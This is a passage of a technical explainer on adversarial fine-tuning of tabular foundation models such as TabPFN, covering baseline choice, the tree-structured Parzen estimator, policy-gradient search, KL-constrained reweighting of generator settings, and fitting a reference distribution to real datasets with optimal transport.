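The RTFM results on real data show why it helps to use different kinds of baselines. On the eye-movement data, where TabPFN v2 fell well behind CatBoost, logistic regression did even worse, with an AUC of 0.594. On a dataset of complications after heart attacks, logistic regression did best, with 0.700 against 0.674 for CatBoost and 0.660 for TabPFN. TabPFN's weakness would have looked much smaller on the first dataset without the boosted trees and the random forest, and on the second without logistic regression. A third boosted-tree program would probably reveal little more, but it would increase the chance that the lowest baseline loss is a lucky result.

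Peroni and colleagues report benchmark results for these methods at their default settings. These settings are convenient for a search but can produce poor probabilities. A baseline that gives the right label a probability of 0.01 on 5% of rows adds 0.23 nats to its average loss from those rows alone, even if it ranks most rows well. This lowers the estimated gap and may hide a real weakness. Rescaling each baseline's probabilities using some held-out labelled rows would reduce this problem with little extra compute.

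Full tuning takes much more compute. One search with 100 settings, 20 tables per setting and seven baselines already requires 14,000 fits. For their tuned TabArena results, Qu and colleagues select the best of 200 random configurations, and doing the same here would bring the total to 2.8 million fits per search. Tuning only at the settings with the highest estimates would be more practical, but it could not recover a region like C, which the first pass would have ranked low. The tuning would have to use only labelled rows. If it used the test rows, the program would take the minimum over 200 times as many noisy losses, and the bias would grow.

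Other tabular foundation models are attractive baselines because they predict in a single pass and often do well without tuning. They also address a growing problem with conventional baselines. As foundation models overtake boosted trees, more regions will have negative estimates, and the adversary will increasingly rank regions by how narrowly the model beats the baselines. TabICLv2 would probably have exposed the weakness on the balance data. However, two networks trained on similar generated tables may share weaknesses, so dropping the conventional methods would be risky.

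### Generators with known label probabilities

Some generators make baselines unnecessary because a program can compute the true probabilities. In the three-equation generator described earlier, $z_3 = z_1 - z_2 + \varepsilon_3$, and the label is positive when $z_3$ is above zero. If the table shows both $z_1$ and $z_2$ as numbers and the noise is standard normal, the probability of a positive label is $F(z_1 - z_2)$, where $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 0.84 when $z_1 - z_2 = 1$. If the table shows only which of four bins $z_2$ falls into, the program has to average over the values in that bin, which is still easy. With dozens of hidden neurons, the same calculation becomes impractical.

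*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more flexible example. It uses normalizing flows, which turn simple Gaussian data into realistic data through a series of reversible steps. These steps lose no information, so the lowest possible error rate stays the same, and Theisen and colleagues can compute it exactly on the Gaussian data. They can also produce datasets with almost any lowest error rate by changing one parameter of the flow. They calculate classification error rather than cross-entropy, but reversible steps also leave the conditional entropy unchanged.

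A designer could also make the entropy easy to estimate by having the generator compute the label probabilities from the visible columns and then draw each label at random. But this would exclude tables in which the label causes some of the columns, as a disease causes symptoms, unless the program could also compute the label probabilities for those tables. Even if such a generator were too narrow for training, a designer could still use it to check how far the baselines' lowest loss is above the true entropy in different regions.

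## Searching the parameter space for weak regions

The adversary can find settings with a large estimated gap only by trying them. A small change in θ may switch an activation function or add a column, and the predictions of boosted trees change in jumps, so the gap has no usable gradient with respect to θ. The search treats the whole calculation as a black box that takes a setting and returns a single number, the estimated gap. (If the generator is differentiable, an adversary can adjust it by gradient ascent instead.)

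### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

Peroni and colleagues search with the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which developers more often use to tune training options such as the learning rate. They run it with Optuna, a free software package. With the package's default settings, a search goes as follows:

1. Try ten random settings and record the estimated gap at each.
2. Sort all trials so far by their gaps. The top 10%, up to a maximum of 25 trials, form the high-gap group, and the rest form the low-gap group.
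3. Estimate the density of each group over the parameter space, $p_{\text{high}}(\theta)$ and $p_{\text{low}}(\theta)$.
4. Draw 24 candidate settings from $p_{\text{high}}$ and choose the one with the highest ratio $p_{\text{high}}(\theta)/p_{\text{low}}(\theta)$.
5. Measure the gap at the chosen setting, add it to the record and return to step 2.

To estimate a density, the program places a small bell curve on each tried value in the group and adds the curves together. For parameters with named options, it gives most of the weight to the option tried and divides the rest among the others. It also adds one broad curve over the whole range, so that no setting has zero density. In a test in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023), a search without this broad curve stopped exploring once it had found one good area.

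The ratio in step 4 ranks settings by their chance of joining the high-gap group. Let δ* be the gap that separates the two groups and γ the share of trials above it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\hat\delta \ge \delta^* \mid \theta) = \frac{\gamma\, p_{\text{high}}(\theta)}{\gamma\, p_{\text{high}}(\theta) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\text{low}}(\theta)},$$

which rises whenever the ratio rises. Suppose that after 50 trials, tanh accounts for four of the five high-gap trials and nine of the other 45. Without smoothing, the ratio for tanh is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the formula gives a probability of 0.31. This is simply the fraction of tanh trials that had high gaps, 4 out of 13. If ReLU accounts for one high-gap trial and 12 of the others, its ratio is 0.75 and its probability is 0.08. The next setting will therefore probably use tanh.

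The formula depends only on the chance of passing the threshold, not on the margin. Watanabe notes that the method therefore tends to search close to settings that have already done well. This is efficient for finding one good learning rate, but an adversary searching for several weak regions may use most of its 100 trials on the first one it finds.

Another limitation applies to versions of Optuna before 5, which by default estimated a separate density for each parameter. Suppose a model is weak on small tables of categorical columns and on large tables of numerical columns. Separate densities would favour small and large tables equally, and likewise categorical and numerical columns, so about half of the candidates would be small numerical tables or large categorical ones, where the model has no weakness. A joint density avoids this by keeping the values from each trial together. In Watanabe's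 tests, joint densities did better on most problems, and they became the default for single-objective searches in version 5, released in September 2026. The RTFM experiments predate that release, and Peroni and colleagues do not report their search options, so they may well have used separate densities.

### The cost of one search

One search runs 14,000 baseline fits in 100 batches, with one batch of 140 fits for each setting. The fits in a batch run at the same time, but the batches run one after another because each proposed setting depends on the earlier results. Each batch takes as long as its slowest fit.

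For RAD-TFM, Peroni and colleagues report about six hours of searching on roughly 140 cores per full training run. If that refers to their longest runs, which have 30 rounds, each search takes about 12 minutes, or seven seconds per setting. The whole run needs 420,000 fits and 840 core-hours. The search also generates 2,000 tables per round to measure gaps, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for the training that follows.

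### Random search as a control

The simplest alternative is to draw all 100 settings at random. If a weak region makes up a fraction p of the parameter space, the chance that at least one trial lands in it is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}.$$

With 100 trials, random search has a 95% chance of sampling a weak region at least once if the region fills 3% of the space, but only about a 10% chance if it fills 0.1%. Random search is therefore a good alternative to the Parzen estimator when weak regions are large, but a poor one when they are small. Its trials can also all run in parallel if there are enough cores, and its results cover the whole space evenly, whereas the Parzen estimator tests some areas heavily and others hardly at all.

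A fair control would use the same number of trials and tables, and would compare the largest gaps each method found after measuring them again on new tables. Peroni and colleagues do not report this comparison for either version of their method, so it is unclear how much the Parzen estimator contributes.

### Policy-gradient search

A policy-gradient search trains a second model, called the policy, to propose settings. The policy assigns a probability to every setting and gradually moves this probability towards settings with high rewards, which here are large estimated gaps. It usually chooses the parameters one at a time, so the probability of a complete setting is a product:

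$$\pi_\omega(\theta) = \prod_{c=1}^{C} \pi_\omega(\theta_c \mid \theta_1,\dots,\theta_{c-1}).$$

Here ω stands for the policy's weights, C is the number of parameters and θ_c is the value chosen for parameter c. The aim is to increase the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}[R(\theta)]$. Since $\nabla_\omega \pi_\omega = \pi_\omega \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega$,

$$\nabla_\omega \sum_\theta \pi_\omega(\theta) R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\omega}\left[R(\theta)\, \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(\theta)\right].$$

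The right side contains the gradient of the policy but not of the reward, so the generator and the baselines can remain black boxes. The REINFORCE formula estimates this expectation from a batch of B settings:

$$\nabla_\omega \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} R_b\, \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(\theta_{b,c} \mid \theta_{b,1},\dots,\theta_{b,c-1}),$$

where θ_{b,c} is the value of parameter c in the b-th setting and R_b is the reward for that setting. The program then moves ω a small step in this direction and draws a new batch.

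For example, take a policy that chooses only the activation function and starts with probability 0.25 on each of the four options. The gap is 0.3 for tanh and 0.1 for the others, so the average reward is 0.15. The policy has one adjustable score per option and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The expected gradient for each score is then the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.15) = 0.0375 for tanh and −0.0125 for each of the others. The policy slowly shifts towards tanh, but a single batch may push it the wrong way, because each update depends on which options came up and on the noise in their gaps.

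### Comparing the methods on rendered objects

*Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared a policy-gradient search with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide which setting to try next. The Parzen estimator is a form of Bayesian optimization, but Shu and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is.

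The experiment tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet34, on rendered pictures of 3D objects from 55 classes. For each class, the search used the validation object that the classifier recognised with the most confidence. It could change nine settings, including the camera's position and the brightness of the lights, to make the classifier fail on that object. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class, so lower values mean a more successful search.

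| Classifier | Search | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimization | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| AlexNet | Policy gradient | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimization | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| ResNet34 | Policy gradient | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |

Bayesian optimization found weaknesses sooner than the policy, which had made almost no progress after 100 steps. By 300 steps, the policy was ahead on both classifiers. In a separate test on ResNet34, Bayesian optimization still led after 200 steps, with 49.8% against 63.8% for the policy.

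The policy's later advantage is less convincing than it looks because, according to the pseudocode, each search is scored on the last image it tried, not the worst one it found. The results fit this reading, since the policy's score on AlexNet rose slightly over 100 steps, even though 100 random images would almost certainly include one worse than the first. Scoring the last image favours the policy because a policy keeps proposing similar settings once it has found a weakness. Bayesian optimization continues to explore, so its last image may be much easier than its worst one.

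A step may also have used more images for the policy than for Bayesian optimization. The policy updated its weights once per batch of 32 images. If each step was one batch, the policy used 16,000 images in 500 steps, while Bayesian optimization used 500. If each step was one image, the policy made only about 15 updates, which seems too few to bring the probability down from 64% to 2%.

### When each method suits

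In the RTFM experiments, the main argument against a policy-gradient search is the time each setting takes. At seven seconds per setting, a policy that needs 16,000 settings would take about 32 hours, whereas the current search takes 12 minutes. A policy-gradient search makes more sense when each test is quick, such as rendering one image and running one classifier. It is also useful for obtaining a distribution of difficult settings and not just a list. Shu and colleagues point out that its computation per step does not grow as the search continues, whereas a Gaussian process needs more computation with every result.

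Gaussian processes are a better choice when each test is slow and the parameters are few and mostly continuous. Watanabe compared several optimizers on mathematical test functions and tuning problems. HEBO, which uses a Gaussian process, consistently beat the Parzen estimator except on functions with 30 parameters. HEBO also took 2.5 hours to propose 200 settings for a 30-parameter function. When a test takes only seconds, choosing the next setting could take longer than running the test.

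The Parzen estimator suits a budget of a few hundred tests and a mixture of numerical and named parameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that the estimator copes well with parameters that matter only under certain conditions. RAD-TFM has one such parameter, the number of categories per categorical column, which has no effect if a table has no categorical columns.

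### The luckiest of 100 trials

All of these methods select settings using noisy measurements. Suppose the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tables. The mean of 20 tables then has a standard error of 0.1/√20 ≈ 0.022. If the true gap were zero at all 100 settings, the largest estimate would still average about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.056, so the search would identify a weakness where none existed.

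When the true gaps do differ, the setting with the largest measured gap usually ranks first through both real weakness and luck. If the true gaps have standard deviation τ and the estimates have standard error s, a setting's expected true gap is τ²/(τ² + s²) times its measured gap, with both gaps taken relative to the average over all settings. The following values assume normal distributions and 100 independent random trials.

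| Standard deviation of true gaps (τ) | Winner's measured gap | Winner's expected true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 0.257 | 0.245 |

Luck contributes little to the winner's measured gap while the model has large weaknesses, but it contributes more than half when τ is 0.02. Its share is therefore likely to grow as training closes the larger gaps.

The Parzen estimator partly corrects such errors during the search. It tries more settings near a lucky one, and their ordinary results on new tables lower the density ratio in that area. But the lucky trial keeps its original score, and Peroni and colleagues use these scores to set the training weights without measuring the top settings again.

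A second measurement would improve the estimates. For example, the program could generate 100 new tables at each of the ten settings with the largest estimates. This would take 7,000 more fits, half as many as the search used, and reduce the standard error to 0.01. If all the true gaps were zero, the largest of the ten new estimates would average only about 0.015. The new estimates should replace the old ones, since averaging the two would retain some of the chance error that helped these settings get selected. New tables do not remove the separate bias from taking the lowest baseline loss on each table.

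### A region or an isolated point

If a large gap appears again in a second measurement, the model is weak at that setting. To find how far the weakness extends, the program can change one parameter at a time and measure the gap at each neighbouring setting. In RTFM, moving each numerical parameter and the network size one step up and down, and trying every other named option, gives at most 17 neighbours. Testing 17 neighbours with 20 tables each takes 2,380 fits, about a sixth as many as a search. If changing a parameter does not reduce the gap, that parameter is not essential to the weakness. Changes that do reduce the gap mark the edges of the weak region.

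For many parameters, an isolated weakness is unlikely because the generator draws values around each setting. With a spread of 0.1, the distributions for categorical shares of 0.4 and 0.5 overlap by about 62%, so a gap that is large at one setting and absent at the other is more likely to be noise. This argument does not apply to the larger network sizes, which are much further apart.

Comparing the winning settings from repeated searches provides another check. In RTFM, 16 of the 29 winning settings use the smallest of the five network sizes, whereas an even spread would give about six. All 16 have few columns, but they include all four activation functions, between two and eight classes, and categorical shares from 0.1 to 1. They seem to form a broad region of small tables from small networks, in which the other parameters matter less.

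However, the same pattern could arise if the gaps were noisier there, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to come from the noisiest settings. Tables from very small random networks might well differ more from one draw to the next. New measurements at the settings with the largest gaps could distinguish the two explanations, but Peroni and colleagues report none.

Planting a known weakness in a model tests whether the search can find it. Shu and colleagues trained ResNet34 only on views within 30 degrees of the horizontal, then let the policy choose any camera angle. They plotted 100 images from the search with 100 random ones. As expected, the misclassified images formed two large groups, one seen from above and one from below. The test was easy because two-thirds of the possible range of camera elevations lay outside the training range, so random images alone would probably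 have revealed the weakness. A harder test would plant a weakness in 1% of the space or less, where random search often fails.

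## Turning weak regions into a training distribution

A search produces 100 settings and an estimated gap for each. The program then has to determine what share of the training tables should come from each setting.

Under the plain minimax objective, every table would come from the setting with the largest gap. Peroni and colleagues reject this because the model could overfit to that part of the parameter space. For example, if every table in a round has five binary columns and a linear rule, the model can lower its loss by treating all tables as if they were like this, and its predictions on other tables may get worse. The largest estimated gap is also partly due to chance, so the whole round might be drawn from a setting where the model has no real weakness.

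The problem appears in a toy model with a single weight w and two settings, whose gaps are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². At w = 1 the gaps are 0 and 4. Training only on the second setting moves w to −1, where the gaps are 4 and 0, and the next round moves it back. The worst gap is 4 after every round, although w = 0 would reduce it to 1. If 68% of the tables instead come from the weaker setting and 32% from the other, training ends at w = −0.36. The weight still changes sign each round, but the worst gap falls to 1.85.

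The weakest setting also changed from round to round in RTFM, even though each round of training covered many settings. It had five columns, all categorical, in the second round; 200 columns, 40% of them categorical, in the third; and six columns, all categorical, in the fourth. Noise in the search probably explains some of this change.

### Limiting the adversary

Instead of a single setting, the adversary can choose a distribution Q over all n settings, where $q_i$ is the share of training tables from setting $\theta_i$. Without a limit, it would still put all the weight on the largest gap, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Peroni and colleagues therefore require Q to stay close to a reference distribution P. Writing $\delta_i$ for the estimated gap at $\theta_i$, the adversary's problem is

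$$\max_Q \sum_i q_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \rho.$$

The KL divergence is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves away from it. If Q drops some settings entirely and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is −log s, where s is the total probability P gives to the remaining settings. A limit of ρ = 0.1 therefore lets the adversary drop settings that make up at most 9.5% of P.

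To solve the problem, we add a multiplier 1/η for the KL limit and a multiplier μ for the condition that the weights sum to 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i q_i\delta_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \rho\right) - \mu\left(\sum_i q_i - 1\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives

$$\delta_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + 1\right) - \mu = 0.$$

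Solving for $q_i$ and choosing μ so that the weights sum to 1, we get

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\eta\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\eta\delta_j}}.$$

This is the global maximum, because the objective is linear in Q and the KL divergence is convex. Each setting keeps its share under P, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its gap. The number η is called the inverse temperature. At η = 0, Q equals P, and as η grows, the weight moves towards the largest gap. (The proof in RAD-TFM uses the letter η for the temperature, which is 1/η here.)

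*Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) derives the same exponential form for a much wider class of problems, including continuous distributions. Methods that reweight groups of real training data also use similar weights.

The formula fails when the limit ρ is too loose. If the set A of settings with the largest gap has probability P(A) under the reference distribution, moving all the weight to A gives a KL divergence of −log P(A) from that distribution. When ρ is at least this large, the adversary can do this, and the limit has no effect.

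If P is uniform, every $p_i$ is 1/n, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_i q_i\log q_i + \log n = \log n - H(Q),$$

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Limiting the divergence to ρ is then the same as requiring an entropy of at least log n − ρ. RTFM, which has no reference distribution, states its limit in this form, with a minimum entropy of c log n for some c between 0 and 1. RAD-TFM sets ρ to a fraction of the largest possible divergence, and the fraction is 0.1 in the experiments. With a uniform P, this corresponds to c = 0.9 in RTFM. Peroni and colleagues do not give the value of c that they used there.

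### A worked example

Suppose a search has tried four settings, with gaps of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and P is uniform. The largest possible divergence is log 4 ≈ 1.386, which the adversary reaches by putting all the weight on one setting. Limiting the divergence to a tenth of this maximum means setting ρ = 0.139, which gives η ≈ 4.3. The table compares this with other values of η.

| η | Weights | Share of maximum KL | Average gap under Q |
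|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0% | 0.113 |
| 4.3 | 0.488, 0.208, 0.168, 0.136 | 10% | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.789, 0.107, 0.065, 0.039 | 47% | 0.251 |
| no limit | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.300 |

With the limit of one tenth, almost half of the training tables come from the weakest setting, and more than an eighth still come from the setting with no gap. At η = 10, only about one table in 25 comes from the setting with no gap, so the model is much less protected against forgetting it.

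The program can find η by bisection, since no formula gives it directly. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to η is η times the variance of the gaps under Q. This is positive unless all the gaps are equal, so the divergence always rises with η. The program starts with a range of 0 to 16 and tries the midpoint, 8. The divergence there is 0.462, above the target of 0.139, so η must be between 0 and 8. The next midpoints are 4 (0.122, too low), 6 (0.274, too high), 5 (0.191, too high), 4.5 (0.155, too high) and 4.25 (0.138, slightly too low). After these six trials, the range is 4.25 to 4.5. The trials require no new tables or baseline fits, so they add negligible computation.

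The same fraction allows more concentration when there are more settings. With 100 settings and a uniform P, a limit of one tenth gives ρ = 0.46. A single setting can then have a weight of up to 0.21, or 21 times its weight under P.

Only the relative sizes of the gaps affect the weights. If every gap in the example were ten times smaller, η would be ten times larger and the weights would be the same. Adding a constant to every gap also leaves the weights unchanged, so the adversary favours some settings even when the model beats the baselines on all of them. Late in training, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, but the adversary still concentrates on them as strongly as it did on the large gaps at the start.

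Fixing η in advance would avoid this. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) describes this version of the problem, in which a penalty proportional to the KL divergence replaces a fixed limit on it. With η held at 4.3 and gaps ten times smaller, the weights would be about 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24, so the training distribution would be close to P again. But someone has to choose η to suit the scale of the gaps.

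Another weakness of the entropy limit is that it ignores how similar the settings are. The Parzen estimator tends to try many settings close to those that have already done well. If 60 of the 100 trials are small variations on one setting, a uniform distribution over the trials draws 60% of the training tables from that region even before the adversary shifts any weight. The model may therefore train mostly on one region, even though the limit prevents it from training on a single setting. Merging nearby trials would help, as would giving a smaller $p_i$ to trials with many close neighbours.

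There is little guidance on how large ρ should be. Hu and Hong list this as a limitation of the approach, though they note that data can suggest a limit when the distribution covers a finite set of values. Peroni and colleagues report no comparison of different limits, so it is unclear whether a tenth is a good choice.

### Training with ordinary gradient steps

Once the program has found Q, training works much as it did in pretraining. For each table in a batch, the program draws a setting from Q, then a generator from that setting and a table from the generator. It then takes a gradient step on the usual cross-entropy loss. In the four-setting example, a batch of 64 tables would on average contain 31 from the weakest setting and nine from the strongest.

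The program can use this loss even though the adversary maximises the gap. The gap is the model's loss minus the lowest baseline loss, and the baseline loss does not depend on the model's weights W. The two therefore have the same gradient:

$$\nabla_W \delta_i(W) = \nabla_W\, \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p(\Phi;\theta_i)}\left[L(W;\phi)\right].$$

The baselines affect the choice of Q, but the program does not need to fit them to the training tables. This is still true once the baselines include the original model, because its copy of the weights stays frozen.

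A less obvious point is that Q itself depends on W, since changing the model changes the gaps. The gradient of the average gap has two parts:

$$\nabla_W\sum_i q_i\delta_i = \sum_i q_i\nabla_W\delta_i + \sum_i \delta_i\nabla_W q_i.$$

Fortunately, the second part is zero. The condition for the best Q says that $\delta_i = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+1\right)+\mu$. Substituting this gives

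$$\sum_i\delta_i\nabla_W q_i = \frac{1}{\eta}\nabla_W \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \mu\nabla_W\sum_i q_i = 0,$$

because the divergence stays at ρ and the weights always sum to 1. The program can therefore treat Q as constant when it computes the gradient. This is an instance of Danskin's theorem: if a maximum has a single maximiser, its gradient is the gradient of the objective with the maximiser held fixed.

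Differentiating through the exponential weights with η fixed would give the wrong gradient for this problem. In the example, the weakest setting would count for 0.75 of the gradient instead of 0.49, and the strongest for 0.03 instead of 0.14.

The requirement of a single maximiser matters. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which trains image classifiers on altered pictures, used Danskin's theorem to argue that a gradient step at any one worst-case picture reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which such a step increases that loss.

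This can happen when settings tie. Suppose two settings have gaps of 0.3 + w and 0.3 − w, and w is 0. A step that reduces the first gap increases the second, so the worst gap rises. The KL limit avoids this if another setting has a smaller gap and the limit is tight enough to keep some weight on it. The best Q is then unique and divides the weight between the tied settings in proportion to P. If P gives them equal probability, their gradients cancel and w stays at 0.

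The program solves the adversary's problem only approximately. It estimates the gaps from 20 tables per setting, tries only 100 settings, and keeps Q fixed for a whole round while W changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly notes that, for attacks on images, the theorem does not strictly apply when the search for the worst case is approximate, but that the training generally works.

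In RAD-TFM, keeping Q fixed probably causes the smallest of these errors, because each round takes only about 16 to 47 gradient steps (1,000 to 3,000 tables in batches of 64) at a learning rate of 0.00001.

### Fitting the reference distribution to real data

A uniform P gives the adversary no information about which tables occur in practice. RAD-TFM fits P to a collection of real datasets so that the adversary searches for weaknesses on similar tables. Peroni and colleagues fit P to the training rows of the datasets in each benchmark. This takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor, and later training runs in the same field can reuse the fitted P.

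Bouadi and colleagues provide some independent support for making generated tables more realistic. Their generator improved accuracy and produced relationships between columns closer to those in real datasets. However, it differed from the others in several ways, so the realism may not have caused the improvement. In RAD-TFM's benchmark results, the fitted P improves accuracy even without an adversary.

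Real tables have different columns, so the program cannot compare them cell by cell. It describes each table by 64 statistics in three blocks.

| Block | Number | What the statistics describe |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | 24 | Number of columns, categorical share, missing values, variety of values within columns |
| Geometry | 24 | Skew, tails, outliers and correlations of the numerical columns |
| Learnability | 16 | Number and balance of classes, how strongly columns relate to the label, how well the classes separate |

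Properties such as skewness have one value per column. The program summarizes each of these properties by the mean, standard deviation, median and two quartiles of its values, so every table has a description of the same length. The program leaves out the number of rows, which is the same for all the generated tables.

The program rescales each statistic by its mean and standard deviation across the real datasets. The squared distance between two tables is then

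$$d^2 = \sum_b \frac{1}{3d_b}\,\|z_b - z'_b\|^2,$$

where $z_b$ and $z'_b$ hold the rescaled statistics in block b and $d_b$ is the number of statistics in it. Dividing by $d_b$ keeps the larger blocks from dominating. A difference of one standard deviation adds 1/72 in the schema or geometry block and 1/48 in the learnability block.

The program next searches for settings whose tables are close to the real ones. A single setting rarely covers a whole field, so the search rewards partial coverage. For each setting, the program generates a group of tables and computes a smoothed distance from each real dataset to the nearest tables in the group. It averages these distances, giving more weight to real datasets that earlier settings have not covered well.

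For example, suppose the first setting's distances from three real datasets are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. The datasets' weights for the next trial are proportional to these distances, so they are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75. A second setting at distances of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 has a weighted average of 0.55, while repeating the first setting would give 1.19. The second setting scores better because it is closer to the third dataset, even though its unweighted average distance is larger (0.80 against 0.67).

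The optimiser in the pseudocode keeps each setting's original score even after the weights change, which may make this search less efficient. In the example, the first setting keeps its score of 0.67 instead of the 1.19 it would get now, so the optimiser may continue to try settings near it. Recomputing the old scores would take little computation, because the distances do not change.

The last step uses optimal transport to combine the settings into one distribution. Each real dataset has equal mass, and each setting divides its weight equally among its generated tables. Optimal transport finds the way to move mass between the generated tables and the real ones that minimizes the total mass moved, weighted by the squared distance between tables. The program adjusts the settings' weights to make this total as small as possible.

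Suppose three of four real datasets match setting A exactly and the fourth matches setting B, at a distance of 2 from the others. Weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B make the transport cost zero. With equal weights, a quarter of the mass would have to move from B's tables to the datasets that match A, at a cost of 0.25 × 2² = 1. The fitted weights therefore reflect how common each kind of table is in the collection, and settings that add nothing useful get very little weight.

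Solving transport problems exactly is slow when there are many points. In *Sinkhorn Distances*, Cuturi (2013) added an entropy term that makes the solution smoother and allows a much simpler method, the Sinkhorn algorithm. The algorithm starts with a table of possible movements of mass, in which movements between closer points get larger entries. It rescales the rows to match the required totals for the real datasets, then the columns to match those for the generated tables, and repeats until both match. Cuturi reports that this is several orders of magnitude faster than standard solvers. RAD-TFM runs the algorithm inside gradient descent on the settings' weights.

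A low smoothed transport cost does not guarantee good coverage. For the currency tables that the original generators could not match, adding time structure lowered the cost from about 2 to −0.6, below the upper bound of 0.2 that Peroni and colleagues give for their other fields. Yet only 5% of the currency datasets were then covered. Costs from different fields are also hard to compare, because the entropy term can make the cost negative and its size depends on the number of tables.

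Peroni and colleagues also do not explain how the search for realistic settings connects to the adversary's search for weak ones. The fitted P gives weight only to the settings from the first search, but the pseudocode lets the adversary search the whole parameter space, where almost every setting would have $p_i = 0$ and therefore no weight in training. Presumably, the adversary either searches only the settings in P or uses some rule to assign probabilities to new ones.

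### The settings chosen for different fields

Peroni and colleagues list the setting with the highest first-round weight for each benchmark. The table below shows the three that cover a single field.

| Parameter | Genomics | Healthcare | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the random network | large | small | large |
| Columns | 200 | 5 | 65 |
| Classes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation function | ReLU | identity | ELU |
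| Sparsity | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Categorical share | 0 | 1 (two categories each) | 0 |
| Missing values | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Class balance | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The genomics setting has only numerical columns, as most of the real datasets do, and the maximum number the generator allows. The healthcare setting produces small tables of yes-or-no columns with a noisy linear rule, similar to a short symptom checklist.

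The weight $q_i$ depends on both $p_i$ and the gap $\delta_i$, so a setting can come first because it resembles many real tables or because the model does badly on it. The 40% of missing values for genomics may be an example of the second, since gene-expression tables usually have few empty cells. Listing $p_i$ and $\delta_i$ separately would show which reason applies.

### When the reference distribution is too narrow or too wide

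If P is too narrow, the adversary cannot find weaknesses outside it. Hu and Hong note that the worst-case distribution covers the same range of outcomes as the reference distribution. A setting with $p_i = 0$ therefore gets no training tables, however large its gap.

A very small probability has almost the same effect. Suppose one setting has a probability of 0.001 and another has 0.1. With η = 4.3, the rarer setting gets the same weight only if its gap is about 1.1 nats larger. A binary classifier that always answers 0.5 has a total loss of 0.69 nats, so a gap that large would require confident wrong answers.

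This is a particular risk when there are few real datasets. The genomics benchmark has 11, and one of them, Madelon, is artificial. A laboratory whose data look different from all of these would get little protection from a P fitted to them. Mixing the fitted P with a small share of a uniform distribution would keep every setting available, but the model would then train on some unrealistic tables.

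Work in robotics suggests letting the reference distribution move. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) describes SimOpt, which adjusts a simulator's parameters until simulated movements match those of a real robot. A KL limit keeps each new distribution close to the previous one, because the robot's control program may not work in simulations too different from those it trained on. Over several updates, the distribution can still move far from its starting point. RAD-TFM currently keeps P fixed during training, but it could update P in a similar way as new real datasets arrive.

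If P is too wide, the adversary can focus much of the training on tables that nobody uses. RTFM's uniform distribution allowed this. More than half of its weakest settings had five or six columns, and training on tables that small would be of little use to someone working with gene-expression data. Improving on them may still help with other tables, but the limit gives no reason to expect it.

A P fitted to real data can also be too wide if the collection is badly chosen. Peroni and colleagues assembled the healthcare benchmark from datasets with a matching tag on OpenML. Six of the 31 datasets contain measurements of handwritten digits, and another concerns the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Fitting P to this collection makes the generated tables resemble the benchmark, but not necessarily hospital records.

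An uneven P also makes the limit harder to interpret. Peroni and colleagues set ρ to a tenth of the maximum divergence given P, which could mean the largest divergence of any Q. That maximum is log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability in P, so a single very unlikely setting can make it large. If the smallest probability is 0.0001, the maximum is 9.2 and the limit is 0.92. Moving all the weight to a setting with a probability of 0.7 gives a divergence of only 0.36, so the adversary could restrict training to that setting. If the maximum were instead defined as −log P(A), the divergence from moving all the weight to the largest gap, a limit of one tenth would always have an effect.

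## Alternating between search and training

A search measures the model's weaknesses at one point in training. Further training changes the model, so the weights in Q go out of date. RTFM and RAD-TFM therefore search again after each short period of training.

### The complete loop

1. Load a pretrained model, such as TabPFN v2, and keep a copy of its original weights, W₀. For RAD-TFM, also fit the reference distribution P to real data.
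2. Freeze the model and estimate its gap at 100 settings, using 20 new tables and seven baseline models at each.
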